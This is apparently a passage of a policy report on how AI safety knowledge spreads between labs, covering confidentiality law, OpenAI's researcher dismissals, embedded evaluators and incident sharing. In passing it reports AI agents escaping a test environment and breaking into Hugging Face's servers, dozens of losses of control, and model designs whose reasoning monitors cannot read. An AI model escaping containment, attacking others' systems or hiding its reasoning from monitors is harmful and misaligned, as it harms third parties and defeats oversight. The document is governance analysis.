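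The choice of these four practices also favours publication as an explanation, because they are famous for the papers researchers wrote about them, which other labs could read. A history like this would miss an unpublished checklist that a tester took from one lab to another, or a good practice that a recruit proposed and her new manager refused. Since all four cases are successes, they cannot show how often people who move between labs succeed in spreading a practice.

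The dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can establish one. Leike joined OpenAI before its 2022 plan, but language models had also improved by then, which would have made any alignment team more interested in getting help from AI. A fair test would need a similar lab that did not hire him, and a record of ordinary decisions, such as when a lab added each test to its standard set, who proposed it and where that person had seen it before. Labs' internal software records may already contain much of this information, but no frontier lab is known to have published it.

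## What confidentiality allows, and ways to share safety knowledge without a move

A researcher who leaves a lab may take with her her general skill, anything already public and most of what she has learned from experience. She may not use or reveal her old employer's trade secrets, even if they would make another lab's models safer. Much of the know-how that makes researchers from rival labs worth hiring falls between general skill and trade secrets.

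### What a leaver may use

US federal law defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and that has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out. A method from a published paper therefore isn't a trade secret. An unpublished training recipe probably qualifies, and a private set of test questions may too. The law allows a rival to discover a secret method through its own honest research.

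The definition covers every kind of scientific, technical and engineering information, with no exception for safety. Suppose a lab has a secret training method that halves how often its models deceive users. An employee who leaves and gives that method to a rival is in the same legal position as one who gives away a faster way to train models. She needs the lab's permission to share it.

The clearest violations involve taking files. The engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands from Google's self-driving car project before he left in 2016, and he later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. But using confidential information from memory can also be a violation. In 1999 the supreme court of Washington state ruled that a former employee of an insurance agency was not free to use confidential client information just because he had memorised it.

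Failed experiments are harder to classify. Most US states base their trade-secret law on the same model act, whose official commentary says that long and expensive research proving a process won't work can be a trade secret. But knowing which variants failed is one of the main things a new hire from another lab can add to what has been published about a safety method. She can't forget that an approach failed, and if she steers her new colleagues away from it, her old employer will struggle to prove that she relied on a secret rather than her own judgement.

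OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where state law voids nearly all promises not to work for a competitor. A California appeal court has also refused to assume that someone who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Google DeepMind's London staff have less freedom to move, because English courts enforce promises not to compete when they consider them reasonable.

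Companies can still sue over what a former employee brings to a new employer. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 for allegedly stealing trade secrets, and OpenAI countersued in November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), OpenAI says that 400 people have moved to it from Apple, and that Apple learned about an unreleased device from an employee it had rehired after six months at OpenAI. The dispute is about hardware, but any lab that hires a rival's safety researcher runs a similar legal risk, and its lawyers may tell the researcher to say less than the law allows.

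### What staff may say about danger

Federal law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A lab can do something dangerous without breaking any law, so this protection doesn't cover every safety concern.

California's frontier AI law narrowed the gap in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. Other employees rely mainly on older laws about reporting illegal conduct. The European Union's trade-secret directive has a broader exception for people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the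 public interest.

These laws help governments learn about a danger, but they give an American researcher no general right to use her employer's secrets to warn a rival lab about a flaw in its models, or to show outside colleagues how her employer tests for such flaws.

Labs' own policies add some protection. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith. OpenAI also has an anonymous reporting line, introduced in April 2024, and tells employees that they may go to agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. AIWI, an AI whistleblowing group, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier lab. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no such policy. AIWI disclosed that it had discussed an earlier version of the policy with OpenAI's leaders.

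A contract can also stop former staff from voicing opinions that reveal no secrets. OpenAI's exit agreements did this until May 2024, when Vox reported that leavers could keep equity they had already earned only if they promised never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Futurism's *Sam Altman Clearly Freaked Out by Reaction to News* quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken anyone's earned equity back, that he hadn't known about the clause and that it embarrassed him.

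OpenAI then removed the promise not to criticise the company from its exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual, according to Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

The following month, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* lists their demands, including an end to such agreements and an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators. The signers accepted that companies could keep protecting trade secrets. When OpenAI withdrew the agreements, former employees were therefore free again to say that its testing was rushed, but they still could not take the tests to Anthropic.

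### The dismissals at OpenAI

The rules are least clear for researchers whose job includes talking to outsiders. OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang became known on 1 October 2026, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the most serious incident of the summer, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

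The dismissals followed a leak investigation. The Information published its story about the design of GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, and within weeks OpenAI's security staff called in several employees, including these three. The Wall Street Journal reports that the company suspected them of passing information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with the researcher on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving reporters any confidential information.

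In a statement on 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Mediafax, drawing on AFP, also reports an accusation that some sensitive information went to an outside review group without the proper procedures.

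The three researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation, and none in writing. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

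Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been arguing for an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it first.

Wang's case involved an executive's email inbox. She says OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive and did not share the contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

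These conversations were delicate because Balesni could not get an industry-wide agreement by talking only to colleagues, but the new model designs he was worried about may have been among OpenAI's most valuable secrets. He had some reason to worry, since Mediafax reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in early September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This does not show that OpenAI dismissed anyone for objecting, and the company could have had both a real leak and an inconvenient critic.

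OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or whether investigators found The Information's source. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also notes the lack of specific reasons. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say in their open letter that the company was developing its procedures during the Hugging Face investigation. Both could be right if OpenAI had clear rules about secrets but hadn't settled how staff should talk to evaluators.

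OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. Transformer names Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who reportedly lost their jobs in April 2024. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document on safety preparations. He said he had removed what he thought was sensitive and then shared it with three outside researchers for comment. The public evidence for this is mainly his own account, but his dispute with OpenAI resembles Balesni's.

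Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. He has an interest in the dispute and is repeating what others told him, but his account is plausible. Employees who don't know which conversation led to a colleague losing their job are likely to avoid permitted conversations too.

The three have since criticised OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors, announced on 16 November, as a retreat from Altman's September promise to give evaluators the kind of access employees have. At the end of November, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* still left open whether the dismissals were justified.

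### What evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outsiders much more access. On 15 October the company said six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to tools and systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture (the models' internal design). It also tells its staff to share information with METR, but makes exceptions, including for architectures, because it considers the risk of leaks high.

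METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood was smaller, running from 21 July to 11 August 2026 with one researcher from each organisation. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but worked under escort on devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information,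 and METR and Redwood said they could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore can't judge how much the redactions matter.

According to the same article, labs worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. Evaluators do change jobs; Korbak, Balesni and Wang all worked for outside organisations before joining OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* therefore includes protocols on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

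These exclusions are harder to accept because some secrets are also safety knowledge. Customer data and legal advice usually reveal little about how to make a model safe, but a model's architecture can determine whether people can read its reasoning. In an example with invented numbers, a model that passes information through 100 layers before writing each piece of a word can take about 100 steps in a row before it has to write something readable. If it went through the same layers 20 times before writing, it could take about 2,000 steps.

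A lab could report the figure of 2,000 without explaining how it trained the model. This would warn others that the model can do more hidden reasoning, but rivals would also learn that such a design works, which might save them months. An evaluator could instead test what the model can solve without writing out its reasoning. The evaluator wouldn't need to know the design, but the test would come too late to affect the decision to train the model.

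When deciding what to share, a lab could weigh how much the information would help a rival build a stronger model against how much less safe other labs would be without it. A test that exposes deception is useful to other labs and reveals little about training, so the case for sharing it is strong. A recipe for mixing training data would help a rival a great deal and usually adds little to safety. Details of a filter against weapons requests should go to other labs but not to the public, which includes the people trying to get around the filter.

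Architectures that hide reasoning score high on both questions, so publishing everything and keeping everything secret are both bad options. A reasonable compromise would be to show them to a few evaluators under strict confidentiality, who could publish their conclusion about monitoring but not the design. Anthropic's exclusion may rule this out for the designs where an outside opinion would be most useful. Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, which would at least let employees know the limits in advance.

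### Sharing knowledge without changing jobs

Labs can also share safety knowledge without anyone changing employers. The ratings in this table are judgements, since nobody has measured how much know-how each channel transfers.

| Channel | Tacit knowledge carried | Capability knowledge exposed | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Little | Potentially a lot, to every lab | Commercial secrecy |
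| Joint evaluation | Some | Little if the models are already public | Distrust and staff time |
| Frontier Model Forum | Some | Little if members discuss only threats | Competition law and limited membership |
| Incident sharing | Some, if reports explain the human mistakes | Depends on the detail | Lawsuits and embarrassment |
| Embedded evaluators | A lot, but mostly to the evaluators | A lot, to a few people | Fear of leaks |

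A paper can convey more know-how if its authors release their code and describe what failed. But researchers get little credit for writing up failures, and a full account of a safety experiment on a frontier model may reveal how the lab trained it. A lab can limit this risk by running the experiment on a small or older model, but other labs then have to test whether the result holds for their newest models.

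In a joint evaluation in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's models resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, schemed, and put the developer's instructions ahead of conflicting ones from users. Neither company had to hand over its private tests or the design of an unreleased model, although each relaxed some safeguards outside its models so that the other could test the models themselves.

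Testers from a rival lab look for different failures, and by discussing a strange result they can pass on some of the judgement that a paper leaves out. But the exchange did not show either company how the other decides whether to launch, and it came after the models were on sale. Distrust was evident even that summer, when WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

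Technical methods can reduce the need for trust. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it could not train a model to pass them. The same source describes a confidential biosecurity test whose secure computation took just over a minute. These methods protect secrets well, but people who see only the score learn almost none of the skill needed to design the test.

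The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives labs a regular place to talk. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but xAI did not. In 2025 the members announced an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous new abilities. Staff who meet regularly can explain how they run a test and learn whom to call when something goes wrong. Unlike INPO in the nuclear industry, the forum is not known to inspect its members' work or grade them.

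Labs can learn from each other's incident reports about problems they wouldn't think to test for. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, other companies admitted similar problems with their own models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The most useful reports explain which warning staff saw first and why they dismissed it. A lab can usually describe this without revealing its training methods, but someone who wants to sue the lab may use the report as evidence.

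California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had developed and tested models without adequate safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the attorney general's claim that OpenAI had admitted at least 80 losses of control but had not answered detailed questions about them. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public material and redacted documents. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab had found. No court has tested the allegations. Whatever the outcome, other labs' lawyers now have a reason to recommend shorter incident reports.

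Aviation has partly solved this through confidential reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected safety reports from pilots and others and removed their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an accidental violation, but not for crimes or accidents. California's AI law requires labs to report critical safety incidents to a state office, which publishes only anonymised summaries. A similar body for near misses could give other labs more detail, but there are so few frontier labs that readers might easily guess whose incident it was.

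Embedded evaluators come closest to replacing a staff move, because they can see how a lab works and ask staff about problems as they arise. But they often have too little time, whereas a researcher who moves labs has spent years learning how her old employer works. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt said was often wrong or overconfident.

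OpenAI's November agreements allow more time but restrict conversations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside the company for four months. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. They might therefore never see informal discussions where staff raise worries about a test. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

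Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce, another of the four assessors, accepted a six-week pilot. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can report which access requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions, and it will give its full findings to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo and Transluce can thus tell readers more about their limits than METR and Redwood could after the summer pilot.

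OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible when a finding describes a security hole that attackers could use, but an open-ended delay would keep other labs from checking for the same hole.

What evaluators learn at one lab may not reach another. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff can compare how the two labs test models and bring better judgement to the next assessment. But they cannot tell Anthropic how OpenAI built a safeguard if OpenAI considers that a secret. A lab that wants its methods to spread could let METR share particular ones, without publishing a paper or waiting for an employee to move to another lab.

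Competition law limits what labs can agree among themselves. Sharing a test of a model's biological weapons knowledge should carry little legal risk, but discussing prices or launch dates carries much more. Labs also can't simply agree not to hire one another's safety staff. In 2010 the US Justice Department challenged similar agreements between Apple, Google and other technology companies. The companies settled and dropped the agreements.

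Agreements to avoid a risky model design are a harder case, because they would restrict competition between the companies' products. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1969 the US government accused large car makers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology to delay introducing it, and the car makers settled without admitting wrongdoing. Regulators might likewise suspect that labs which agree to avoid a more powerful design are trying to save money or keep out a competitor.

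Competition law is a problem for Balesni's proposal, and for the increased contact between labs that Zarkesh wants if they discuss slowing down. Each lab could promise separately and publicly not to build models that hide their reasoning. That is legally safer than a private pact, but a lab could still back out if a rival gained an advantage. Congress could instead require all labs to keep their models' reasoning readable, or give them a limited exemption from competition law so that they could agree on a standard and let outside evaluators check it.
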